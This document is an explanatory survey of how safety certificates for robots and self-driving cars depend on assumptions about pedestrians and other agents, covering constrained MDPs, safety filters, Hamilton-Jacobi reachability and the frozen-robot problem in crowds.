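# Safety guarantees for agents among reactive people and other learning agents

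## What a safety guarantee assumes about other people and machines

A safety guarantee for a robot, a self-driving car or an AI agent is a proof or statistical bound showing that the machine will avoid a specified kind of failure, usually a collision, as long as certain assumptions hold. The guarantee and its assumptions together make up a certificate. The methods come mainly from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Much of this work deals with one machine in a world that follows fixed laws, such as a drone in wind or a robot arm lifting a load. But streets and warehouses also contain people and other machines that respond to what the machine does.

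Researchers call the machine whose safety is in question the ego agent. The other agents are the people and machines around it that it does not control. Every safety guarantee for a shared space assumes something about how the other agents behave, even if its author never states the assumption.

Such assumptions are not a flaw in themselves. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of safe-control methods, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) explain that a guarantee means a system will not suffer a particular class of failure under specified conditions. They call the complaint that guarantees promise "absolute safety" a misunderstanding. Their examples of such conditions include terrain, weather and the behaviour of nearby agents. Unlike terrain and weather, the behaviour of those agents may change in response to an update to the robot's software.

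### Markov decision processes and limits on harm

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition model. For a car near a crossing, the state might be the positions and speeds of the car and a pedestrian, and the actions might be to brake, hold speed or accelerate. The ego agent, here the car, receives a reward at each step. The transition model, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and the ego agent's action a. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. The ego agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and solving the MDP means finding the policy that collects the most reward over time.

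Using an MDP also assumes stationarity, meaning that the transition probabilities do not change over time, as Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) stress in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*.

Reward alone expresses safety badly, since enough time saved can outweigh a crash. Safe reinforcement learning therefore tends to use the constrained MDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) set out in detail in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, for instance a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The policy must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost under a limit d, with later costs usually counting for a little less. The limit applies to the average over runs, so if a run ends at the first collision, d = 0.001 allows roughly one run in a thousand to end that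 way.

A stricter version applies the limit at every step, so no violation is allowed. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such hard limits are difficult to learn and that designers often enforce them with an external safety filter.

### Failure set, safe set and safety filter

The failure set contains the states that the system must never reach, such as any state in which the car touches a person. The safe set contains only the states from which the ego agent can stay out of the failure set forever, so some states are in neither set. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away.

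The proof covers infinitely many future steps by showing that from any state in the safe set, some policy keeps the next state in the set. The same argument applies at every later step. It is easy to find some safe set, since a robot that never moves has one, but hard to find one large enough to be useful.

The boundary of the safe set depends on the assumptions about other agents. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. Suppose it is 8 metres from a crossing where someone is standing at the kerb, and the street is too narrow to swerve. In this same physical situation, the car is in the safe set if we assume the person will stay put, but already outside it if we allow for the person stepping out.

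A safety filter keeps the system in the safe set while it runs. It checks each action that the ordinary policy proposes, lets it through if it is safe, and otherwise replaces or adjusts it, generally with the help of a fallback such as an emergency stop. The rest of the software can then pursue speed or comfort without its own safety proof. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists what a filter needs beyond correct optimisation: fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. A filter that meets all these requirements can still predict a pedestrian's behaviour wrongly, because judging whether an action is safe requires predicting what happens next.

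A safety guarantee can be robust or probabilistic, and both kinds depend on assumptions about behaviour that someone has to choose. A robust guarantee holds for every behaviour in a bounded set. For other agents, this set is called the action bound, and it contains the actions the analysis assumes they can take. A probabilistic guarantee allows a small chance of failure under an assumed distribution of behaviour.

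### How other agents disappear into the transition model

In an MDP the transition model has a place for the ego agent's action and no place for anybody else's. Suppose there is one other agent, a pedestrian, who takes an action b (wait, or step out). Physics supplies T(s′ | s, a, b), the probability of the next state given both actions. Behaviour supplies π₂(b | s), the probability that the pedestrian does b in state s. To get the transition model, one averages over what the pedestrian might do:

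P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues include the same average in their formula for the value of a policy. P depends on both the environment and the other agent's habits, π₂, so anyone who holds P fixed also holds those habits fixed. This assumption is easy to miss because P looks like a description of the environment alone, and designers who estimate it directly from logs may never write π₂ down.

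In control theory, the next state is a function of the current state, the control input and a "disturbance", which covers whatever the model cannot predict. A pedestrian's decision can be part of the disturbance, along with gusts of wind and worn motors.

The crudest way to hold other agents' behaviour fixed is to replay recordings of it. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a driving policy trained in a simulator where all other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. The simulator replays traffic because the reward compares the car with the recorded human driver, and that comparison loses its meaning once the surrounding traffic departs from the recording.

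Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, measured what happens when other road users are replayed from a recording but the car drives differently than it did in that recording. They built 2,636 test scenarios from real driving logs, gave the car a feasible path that differed from the recorded one, and replayed everybody else. The car had at least one collision in 83.46% of scenarios, and the time to collision fell below half a second at some point in 98.14%. They chose scenarios in which the recorded behaviour would conflict with the new path, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary simulations go wrong. In most of those scenes, a real driver would have braked or moved over, but the replayed driver kept following the recording and crashed.

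### Fixed reactions, responses to a policy, and learning

Other agents can depart from a fixed script in three ways, and each does different damage to a certificate.

The mildest case is a fixed reaction, where other agents respond to what they see by a rule that stays the same. An example is tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose over many rounds whether to cooperate or defect. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. If the state includes the last round's moves, the ego agent faces an ordinary MDP. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues conclude that single-agent methods are enough when the other agents are not learning.

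Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, write a fixed reaction for traffic as

y(t+1) = f(y(t), x(t), u(t), ν(t))

where y is the pedestrian's state, x the car's state, u the car's action and ν a random term for the pedestrian's intentions. The function f stays put. What moves is the data. When the car drives differently, x and u take different values, and the same f produces different walking. Records of people crossing in front of a slow car therefore do not carry over to a car that accelerates, and a statistical bound fitted to those records is void after the update. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift: the ego agent's own change of policy has changed how the others behave. A certificate that leaves x and u out of the pedestrian's rule holds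 for one style of driving only.

Other agents' responses are harder to model when they depend on what those agents know or expect about the ego agent's general behavior, as well as on what they see it do. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give an example in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In their thought experiment, an automated car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which it has picked, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day, and careful driving appears to reduce accidents while making trips only slightly longer. The careful car then goes on sale everywhere. Drivers learn that it rarely takes risks, so they cut it off and deny it right of way. Its trips become much longer, and some of the safety gain disappears. The experiment correctly measured how careful driving performs when other drivers don't know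 to expect it, but those results don't predict how it performs once they do.

In the model of Bell and colleagues, the transition probabilities depend on the state, the action and the policy itself. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, likewise make the transition model depend on the policy π, writing it as P_π. This dependence separates the policy that chooses the actions from the policy to which the surroundings have adjusted, a distinction that an ordinary MDP does not make. A certificate computed for a new policy from old logs evaluates that policy in surroundings still adjusted to the old one.

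While any one policy stays in place, P_π is an ordinary stationary model, so the problem arises when the policy is updated. Mandal and colleagues also assume that small changes in policy cause only small changes in the environment, which makes the response far more orderly than arbitrary drift. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most work in reinforcement learning ignores the effect of a deployed policy on its environment altogether.

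Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people respond to a known policy. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which 36 participants jaywalked more often in front of automated vehicles, largely because the risk was lower and not because the vehicles were automated. The sample was small and the task was a game about delivering pizza, but the direction of the effect fits the thought experiment.

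The last possibility is that the other agents learn, meaning that their response rule itself changes with experience. Now the ego agent can keep exactly the same policy and its certificate can still expire. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, state this as an inequality: an agent's expected return before the others update differs from its return afterwards, with its own policy and the rules of the game untouched. From the ego agent's side the environment has become nonstationary, and proofs that rely on a stationary one no longer apply. (When the ego agent learns as well, each side is chasing a moving target, which needs a formal account of its own.)

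In principle, an MDP could still model agents that learn if its state included everyone's past experience, because a learning procedure is itself a rule that turns a history into a behaviour. But no car has access to the history of every pedestrian it meets.

In practice, learning is hard to separate from a response to the policy, because people need time to find out what the policy is. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models an environment that adjusts gradually because it depends on both the deployed policy and what the environment was like before. In such an environment, a safety test in the first week after a launch would measure how people behave while they are still adjusting.

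### The slow-car example

In this invented example, a company has logs of a car that approaches a crossing fast. Pedestrians step out in front of it on 2% of approaches, and 5% of those step-outs end in a collision. The collision risk per approach is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The company now makes the car approach slowly, and certifies the new policy with the old pedestrian model. The certificate again gives 0.1%, which just meets the limit of d = 0.001. But people at the crossing see that the car is slow, and step out on 40% of approaches. If 5% of step-outs still end in a collision, the real risk is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2%, which is twenty times the certified figure.

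A slower car also stops sooner, so the share of step-outs that end in a collision would probably fall below 5%. But it would have to fall to 0.25%, or one collision in 400 step-outs, to bring the risk back to the certified level.

This is a fixed reaction, provided that people are responding to the speed they see. They have learned nothing new and need not know whose car it is. The model is wrong because it uses one step-out rate for all speeds. Fixing it requires making the step-out probability depend on the car's speed and distance, and collecting data on slow approaches. Adding speed to the model without the new data would not help much, because the fast-car logs contain no slow approaches from which to estimate the step-out rate for slow cars.

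*Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* supports the assumption that slowing down draws people into the road. In its experiment, 29 participants each completed 90 crossing trials. When an automated car was braking for traffic lights rather than for them, they still crossed in 54 to 57% of trials. The researchers excluded one further participant, whom the car had hit in 17 of 18 such trials. These rates are specific to that set-up and can't replace the 40% figure, but they show people acting on a car's deceleration while misreading its purpose.

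The same repair fails if the story changes slightly. If people step out because they have heard that this make of car always brakes, they will do so at any speed, and the company needs data gathered under the new policy, after its reputation has spread. If the rate rises from 40% in March to 55% in June with the same software, people are learning, and a single new measurement will become outdated like the old one. The company must then keep measuring or defend an assumption about how far and how fast people will change.

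When a model mispredicts how people will behave, the data do not always show why. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) applied a pedestrian model trained on encounters with human-driven vehicles to the recorded paths of automated ones. The model predicted a mean walking speed of 2.17 metres per second, but the real pedestrians averaged 1.08. People may treat automated cars differently even when they move like human-driven ones, or the model may handle motion unlike its training data poorly. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, which call for different fixes.

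Researchers have taken five positions on what a safety certificate may assume about other agents, instead of assuming that they follow a fixed script. Some assume the worst. They set a bound on the other agents' actions and prove safety against every action within it, so the difference between 2% and 40% doesn't matter because the proof already allows for the step-out. Others expect people to cooperate by making room, and plan accordingly. Some try to infer what a particular person intends and rule out actions that don't fit. Others take a more statistical approach and keep the probabilities, recalibrating them as people respond to each new policy. The last group relies on shared rules, and its guarantee holds provided everyone else follows them.

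## Assuming the worst: safety as a game against an adversary

The most cautious approach treats every other agent as an opponent who is trying to cause a collision and is limited only by physics. A proof that holds against such an opponent also holds against real pedestrians, who don't want to be hit but may be distracted, drunk, curious to see what the car will do, or so used to it that they no longer look. The designer has to defend only a claim about how fast people and vehicles can move, and doesn't need a theory of human behaviour.

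### From pursuit games to safe sets

The mathematics comes from games of pursuit. In his 1960s book *Differential Games*, Rufus Isaacs worked out the positions from which a pursuer can always catch an evader when both move continuously and play as well as they can. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) built on this work in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* to compute which states of a system are dangerous. In their version, the evader is the ego agent, the pursuer is the other agent, and capture is a collision. They proved that the pursuer can force a collision from exactly those states where a function V, the solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, is zero or less. Researchers call the method Hamilton-Jacobi reachability because it computes the states from which the system can reach the failure set.

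Mitchell and colleagues tested this worst-case approach on air traffic, where controllers must keep aircraft five nautical miles apart. For pairs of aircraft in recorded traffic over northern California and Nevada, they checked whether either one was in the region from which the other could force a loss of separation. In about 1,600 cases, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. Treating a pilot as an attacker causes few false alarms at cruising altitude, where there is plenty of room. The same assumption would cause many more on a street, where cars and pedestrians routinely pass within a metre or two of each other.

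### The equation term by term

The equation is easier to read when time moves in steps. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give it for a fixed number of steps. With no time limit it becomes

V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_b V(x′) }

Here x is the current state, u the ego agent's action, b the other agent's action, and x′ the next state resulting from all three. The margin g(x) is the system's distance from failure, for instance the gap between two cars, and it is negative inside the failure set. V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur from x onwards if the ego agent acts to maximize that smallest margin and the other agent acts to minimize it within its action bound.

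The inner part of the equation is a one-step lookahead. For each ego action u, the other agent picks the b that leads to the lowest V, and the ego agent chooses the u whose worst-case V is highest.

The outer minimum compares that future with the present, because a collision counts even if the state afterwards is safe. Without it, a car could drive through a pedestrian and still end with a large safety margin. Mitchell and colleagues solved the same problem in continuous time by letting the pursuer freeze the game once the evader enters the failure set.

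To compute V, one starts with V = g and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each pass extends the look-ahead by one step.

The order of max and min means that the ego agent commits to its action first and the other agent chooses after seeing it. This can matter when, for example, two people meet in a corridor and each must pick a side, because the second to pick decides whether they collide. Mitchell and colleagues gave the other agent this advantage on purpose, since they would rather call a safe state unsafe than the reverse. The other agent still can't see the ego agent's future actions. For many vehicles and robots, the order makes no difference because the two agents' actions enter the equations of motion as separate terms. When the order makes no difference, the Isaacs condition is said to hold. *NeHMO* (2026), a motion planner in which one robot arm treats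 another as an adversary, relies on this condition.

In the game, the ego agent can also react at every step to what the other agent has just done, so if the other car swerves, the robot can swerve too. Forward reachability, a simpler worst-case method, does not account for these reactions. It computes everywhere the other agent could be over the next few seconds and keeps the ego agent out of that whole region. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* that the region soon grows so large that the method is practical only over short horizons.

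The safe set contains the states x where V(x) is at least zero. From any of these states, the ego agent can keep V at or above zero whatever the other agent does. (Papers differ on whether a margin of exactly zero counts as a collision. Here it doesn't.) If V(x) is negative, the other agent can force a collision, though it may never do so. Taking the action that achieves the maximum in the equation gives the ego agent a fallback policy. A safety filter can let the ordinary planner choose actions while V is well above zero and switch to the fallback policy as V nears zero.

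### A car and a pedestrian who may step out

A car is d metres from a crossing, travelling at v metres per second, and its brakes can slow it at up to a metres per second squared. The action bound lets a person standing at the kerb step out at any moment and stay in the road for as long as they like. In the worst case, the crossing is therefore occupied whenever the car arrives. The margin g is d, which becomes negative if the car enters the crossing.

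The car's best reply is to brake as hard as it can. It stops after v/a seconds and covers v²/2a metres on the way. The gap is smallest at the end, so

V(d, v) = d − v²/2a

At 12 metres per second, with a maximum braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 144/12 = 12 metres to stop, so it is safe only if it is at least 12 metres from the crossing. At 15 metres, V is 3. At 12 metres, V is 0 and the car must brake fully at once. At 10 metres, V is −2, and the car would enter the crossing at about 4.9 metres per second even with full braking.

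The formula satisfies the equation. Suppose the car brakes at some rate r for a short time Δt. The distance d shrinks by vΔt, and the braking distance shrinks by (r/a)vΔt, so V changes by −v(1 − r/a)Δt. Full braking, r = a, keeps V constant, and anything gentler lowers it. Full braking is therefore the best action, and the highest achievable V at the next step equals the current V. Since V is never larger than d, the outer minimum changes nothing. The same calculation shows how long a filter can wait before it intervenes. Coasting at 12 metres per second lowers V by 12 metres each second, so a car 18 metres away, with V = 6, must start braking within half a second.

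*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes the general pattern for collision avoidance, in which V is the distance to the obstacle minus a nonnegative correction for the machine's dynamics. In this example, the correction is the braking distance.

A different action bound gives a different safe set for the same car on the same street. Suppose the pedestrian is 3 metres from the car's path and can't move faster than 2 metres per second, so they need at least 1.5 seconds to reach it. A car 4 metres long, travelling at 12 metres per second and 8 metres from the line they would walk along, is completely past that line after one second. This car is safe under the second bound if it keeps going, whereas under the first it could already no longer guarantee avoiding a collision. Under the first bound, the car can also never drive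 over the crossing while anyone is standing at the kerb, and this problem gets much worse in crowds.

### What other agents can learn without breaking the proof

The proof covers every sequence of actions inside the bound, so it doesn't depend on the other agent's policy. The guarantee still holds if people respond to the car, learn its habits, bluff, or coordinate to obstruct it. In the slow-car example, a worst-case certificate would have assumed from the beginning that the person steps out every time. It contains no behavioural data that could go out of date, and if people behave better than the worst case, the margin gets larger.

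The ego agent's own software can also change without voiding the certificate, as long as the filter stays in place, because V depends on the physics of the vehicles and on the action bound. A company can therefore replace its planner with one that drives quite differently, even though the resulting endogenous distribution shift would void a statistical bound. Weekly and Bayen (2026) make this argument in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* for self-driving cars and humanoid robots that run on large learned models. They argue that nobody can certify such a model by inspecting it, so the system needs a separate layer underneath whose worst-case behaviour engineers can establish.

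All of this depends on the action bound. A bound set by physics holds whatever people learn, but physical limits allow a wide range of actions, and a fast enough opponent makes every state unsafe. Leung and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the human-driven car has the same power, steering and friction limits as the robot car, so a pursuer that starts far enough away can never catch up. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong, and that with a more capable human car the guarantee may hold only for a limited time.

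Some published bounds are tighter than physics requires. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DualShield*, a planning system for self-driving cars, let their own car turn at up to 60 degrees per second and assume that the others turn at no more than 10. All the simulated cars are the same size, so the lower figure looks less like a limit of the machine than an assumption that drivers roughly keep to their lanes. A driver who swerves hard is outside the certificate. With a bound of this kind, the designer is again relying on how people behave, and people can learn to behave differently. (Other researchers shrink the bound deliberately, by inferring what a particular person intends.)

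### A full-size car against reckless drivers

Leung and colleagues tested the method on X1, a full-size experimental car at Stanford. X1 and a second car started side by side and had to swap lanes within a short distance, like cars joining and leaving a motorway. For safety, the second car was virtual or, in some later runs, a radio-controlled model a tenth of full size, and a person drove it with a joystick. In some trials the human driver swerved blindly towards X1.

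X1's planner chose a path about three times a second, using a probabilistic model of the human driver. A controller underneath it ran 100 times a second and looked up V. When V came close to zero, this controller allowed only steering, braking and acceleration commands that would stop V from falling further even under the worst human response. Among those, it stayed as close to the planned path as it could. A second controller, tested for comparison, switched to the full escape manoeuvre and swerved far out of its lane. The first controller scored almost as well on safety and drove much more smoothly. A third controller, which only followed the plan, did not react to the intrusion.

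X1 avoided collisions even with reckless drivers. But V still fell below zero under both controllers that should have made this impossible, sometimes dropping from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. Taken literally, −0.3 means that the two cars would end up overlapping by 30 centimetres if both sides played optimally from then on. X1 presumably avoided collisions anyway because a careless driver is a much weaker opponent than the one in the proof.

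Leung and colleagues mostly blamed their model of their own car. The calculation assumed X1 could steer to any angle instantly, but the real steering takes about two seconds to go from one extreme to the other. They could not fix this by making the controller step in earlier, because V was only about 0.5 when the cars started side by side. A buffer large enough to make up for the slow steering would have prevented the lane swap even with a considerate driver. A more accurate model would have added one or two variables to the seven they already had, and they doubted they could compute the result.

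### Too many variables for a grid

The standard solvers store V at every point of a grid over the state space. With 20 points per variable, the grid has 8,000 points for three variables and 1.28 billion for seven. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with up to three variables, and described four or five as slow but feasible. Leung and colleagues handled seven variables with a coarse grid of about ten million points, spaced 2.5 metres apart along the road. The computation took about 70 hours, and they list the coarse grid as another possible reason why V fell below zero.

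Solvers have since become much faster, but they still can't handle many more variables than this. Weekly and Bayen solve a three-variable pursuit game in 9 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics card, and a four-variable game 61 times a second. This lets a robot recompute V while moving, for example when the wind changes or a new obstacle appears, instead of relying on a table computed before it set out. But their solver handles only two to four variables, and the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

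Even with few variables, the theorem applies to the exact solution, while the robot uses an approximation. Mitchell and colleagues warn that their numerical errors can go in either direction, so a computed safe set may include unsafe states. Feng and colleagues show how large this effect can be in a test where a simulated human tries to hit a robot vehicle. The human always moves at the robot's top speed and can turn twice as fast, while the robot can also slow down. They ran 20,000 simulations from random starting states. A grid solver called OptimizedDP had declared the starting state safe in 1,569 runs that ended in a collision, and their own neural network had done so in 206. The network declared 35 safe states unsafe, compared with the grid solver's 10. They checked each method against runs of its own policies, so these numbers measure whether V matches what those policies achieve, not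 how far V is from the exact solution. Still, under a true worst-case guarantee, no run from a state declared safe would end in a collision.

### Learning the adversary

Neural networks avoid the grid by learning V from examples. In adversarial reinforcement learning, one network learns ego actions that raise V, another learns attacks that lower it, and a third estimates V from the games they play. A well-known version is ISAACS (iterative soft adversarial actor-critic for safety), which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac published in 2023. Its main practical weakness, according to Feng and colleagues, is that all three networks change at once, so each learns from a moving target and errors build up over long horizons.

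The logical weakness is that training replaces the minimum over all possible attacks with the best attack a network has found. If the learned adversary is weak, V is too high, and nothing in the training reveals the error. Another test by Feng and colleagues shows how a weak adversary can make an agent look safe. They trained an evader to escape from two pursuers and first ran it against pursuers with a conventional planner, which never caught it in 50 trials. Their own learned pursuers caught the same evader 42% of the time.

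Results for larger systems vary widely. On a task with 13 variables, in which a drone flies through a gate, ISAACS classified about 68% of the sampled states as safe, but its policy did not survive from any of them. The newer method of Feng and colleagues classified only about 4% as safe, though most random starting states in this task lead to failure whatever the drone does. It wrongly classified as safe 0.14% of the states from which its policy failed, and wrongly classified as unsafe about 20% of those from which its policy survived. The comparison comes from Feng and colleagues, who say they tuned the baselines carefully.

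Feng and colleagues test the learned safe set statistically to regain some assurance. They look for a part of it in which, with very high confidence, at most 1% of states lead to failure. The robust guarantee is then only probabilistic, and it can cover only the attacks that the simulation includes. Derajić keeps part of the certainty by having his networks learn only a nonnegative correction, which he subtracts from the measured distance. No error in the correction can therefore make a state inside a known obstacle count as safe, although the networks can still underestimate the braking distance.

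### Why safe pairs do not add up

Each additional agent adds a position, heading and speed, so a joint game among three or more vehicles soon has too many variables. The usual shortcut is to solve the game for each pair and require the ego agent to be safe in all of them. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) does this for uncrewed boats because a single function for the whole fleet is hard to find.

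A group of agents can be unsafe even when every pair in it is safe. *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (2019) gives an example with three aircraft. The first can avoid the second only by turning right and the third only by turning left, so it has no action that avoids both.

The same thing can happen to the braking car. It is travelling at 12 metres per second and is exactly 12 metres from the crossing, so it must brake at the full 6 metres per second squared to stop in time. A lorry is following 5 metres behind at the same speed. Suppose the analysis assumes the lorry never speeds up and brakes at 4 metres per second squared as soon as the car brakes. The lorry needs 18 metres to stop, but if the car brakes fully, the lorry has only 12 + 5 = 17 metres and hits it. The car can avoid the lorry by braking a little less, but then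 it enters the crossing.

*Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (2016) extends a pairwise safety guarantee from two vehicles to three by adding coordination logic, but offers no hard guarantee beyond three. *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (2021) proposes dividing vehicles into teams to cover any number of them, but its vehicles cooperate, so it drops the worst-case assumption that made the approach attractive.

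In DualShield, a recent example of what designers do in practice, Yang and colleagues combine pairwise values of V with a diffusion planner, which starts with random manoeuvres and refines them step by step to produce a good one. The planner penalises manoeuvres that pass through states with negative V, and a safety filter then corrects the chosen action before the car acts. They simulated a U-turn into a road with two other cars, each of which randomly gave way, ignored the turning car or accelerated to contest the right of way. The planner's prediction that both would hold a constant speed was often wrong.

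DualShield completed the turn without a collision in all 100 trials, taking 4.7 seconds on average. A diffusion planner that used only distance penalties collided in 10% of trials. A planner that used the same V but a different search method never collided, but it completed only 80% of its turns and took 7.39 seconds. A conventional optimiser avoided collisions by never completing the turn. The results support the main claim for worst-case methods, since a filter built on V prevented collisions even when predictions were wrong.

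These results do not establish the theorem's guarantee. V covered only the next second, but a car travelling at 2 metres per second, the top starting speed of the other cars, needs two seconds to stop with the simulated brakes. The filter always returns an action, but when no action satisfies every pair, it may break the safety constraint at a heavy penalty. The hostile drivers in the simulation accelerated but never swerved. Finally, 100 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%.

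## The frozen robot problem: when no action counts as safe

In DualShield's U-turn test, one planner avoided every collision by never completing the turn. Robots in crowds get stuck in a similar way. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. The planners that Trautman and Krause criticise predict each person's path without accounting for the robot's actions.

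Detours can be worse than stopping. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), which sets out the argument in full, describes a robot that hit a cafeteria wall while trying to keep out of everyone's way.

### A corridor that closes in half a second

Suppose a robot is driving down a corridor 6 metres wide. Three people are walking towards it side by side, 1, 3 and 5 metres from the left wall. The robot's radius and a person's radius add up to 0.5 metres, so the robot's centre must stay at least that far from the centre of each person. Right now the robot's centre has two clear lanes, from 1.5 to 2.5 metres and from 3.5 to 4.5 metres. There is also a narrow gap along each wall, which closes at least as fast as the lanes do.

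The robot needs time to reach the row, so the planner must work out where the people could be by then. Let the action bound allow each person to move sideways at up to w metres per second. After t seconds, the robot's centre must be at least 0.5 + wt metres from the line each person started on. Neighbours are 2 metres apart, so the lanes close when 0.5 + wt reaches 1 metre:

t = 0.5 / w

If the planner assumes that people can sidestep at up to 1 metre per second, it counts the corridor as blocked after half a second. If it assumes 0.5 metres per second, it counts the corridor as blocked after one second. If the robot and the people start 3 metres apart and approach each other at a combined 2 metres per second, they meet after 1.5 seconds, so the planner finds a way through only if it assumes that nobody can sidestep faster than a third of a metre per second.

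At any moment, three people block at most 3 of this corridor's 6 metres. The corridor still counts as blocked because, wherever the robot plans to be, one of them could be there too. Some of this pessimism comes from fixing the robot's path in advance, as forward reachability does.

With six people in the row, 1 metre apart and the outer two half a metre from the walls, the robot has no clear path even if the planner knows exactly where everyone will walk. Each person rules out half a metre on either side, so the six bands cover the whole corridor. To get between two people, the robot would have to brush against both. But if two neighbours each moved 20 centimetres aside, the robot could pass between them with 20 centimetres to spare on each side.

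### Why perfect forecasts do not help

With three people, the robot freezes because uncertainty about their positions grows with time. Many planners predict people's movements with a Kalman filter, which extrapolates each person's velocity and estimates the likely error. That error grows until a new measurement arrives. If the estimate of someone's sideways speed is accurate only to within 0.3 metres per second, their predicted sideways position is accurate to within about 0.3 metres after one second and 0.9 metres after three.

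Engineers have tried to limit this growth in predicted error with more accurate models of how individuals walk. Du Toit and Burdick, whose work Trautman discusses, instead kept the predicted error at the level of sensor noise, reasoning that the robot will measure again before it arrives. Either approach can reopen paths between three people, but neither helps when there are six.

Trautman's general argument starts from the expected cost of a robot path r:

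J(r) = E[ c(r, h₁, …, hₙ) ]

Here h₁ to hₙ are the paths of the n people, and c is the length of the robot's path plus the penalties for collisions. The planner picks the r with the lowest J. If the planner has the people's exact paths, the expectation disappears and J(r) is c(r, h₁, …, hₙ). Adding people to a fixed area uses up free space, so J rises even for the best path until no acceptable path is left.

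Uncertainty can't improve matters. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, use a lower bound to explain why:

min_r E[ c(r, h) ] ≥ E[ min_r c(r, h) ]

The planner on the left must choose one path for all possible futures, so on average it can't do better than the planner on the right, which learns the future before choosing. If the crowd is so dense that the right-hand side is already too high, a better forecast can't bring the left-hand side down to an acceptable level.

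The argument uses a forecast of h that doesn't depend on r, which is "perfect" only if people hold their course whatever the robot does. Real people make room for others. Trautman's recordings include a group walking abreast who spread out to let someone through from the other direction. A forecast that includes this response would show a gap, but the planner can't make such a forecast without first specifying the robot's path.

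Leaving out people's reactions made the certificate too optimistic in the slow-car example, but here it makes the planner too pessimistic. Ignoring other agents' reactions is therefore not reliably cautious.

Trautman claims that individual prediction and its uncertainty have "little to do with" freezing. This goes further than the proof, which shows that better individual prediction is not enough in a sufficiently dense crowd. In a sparser crowd it can be enough, as the three-person corridor shows and Trautman accepts elsewhere in the thesis. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, treat growing uncertainty and missing cooperation as separate causes of freezing.

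### When the set of safe actions is empty

Both causes of freezing also affect worst-case planning. If a safety filter checks people one at a time, an action must pass the check for every person, so each additional person can reduce the set of allowed actions but never expand it.

In a crowd, the safety filter usually rules out forward movement first, leaving the robot to stand still or back away. If those actions also fail the safety test, no safe action remains, and the filter must either break one of its constraints, as DualShield's filter may do, or use an emergency stop without a proof that stopping is safe. In a strict worst case, standing still often fails because an adversarial pedestrian can walk into a stationary robot. A designer who wants stopping to count as safe has to exclude such collisions from the failure set.

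The car that could never drive over a crossing while someone stood at the kerb is a frozen robot, though only one person is involved. It freezes because its bound on that person's actions is too wide. An engineer can check whether another frozen robot has the same problem by shrinking the bound until each person has a single predicted path. If a way through appears, better prediction or a tighter bound will help. Otherwise the robot must wait, take another route, or use a model in which people respond to it.

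Even planners that expect some cooperation can be left with no safe action. In optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), each agent chooses a velocity on the assumption that the others will do their share to avoid a collision. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) reports that under such methods there is often no collision-free velocity in dense crowds.

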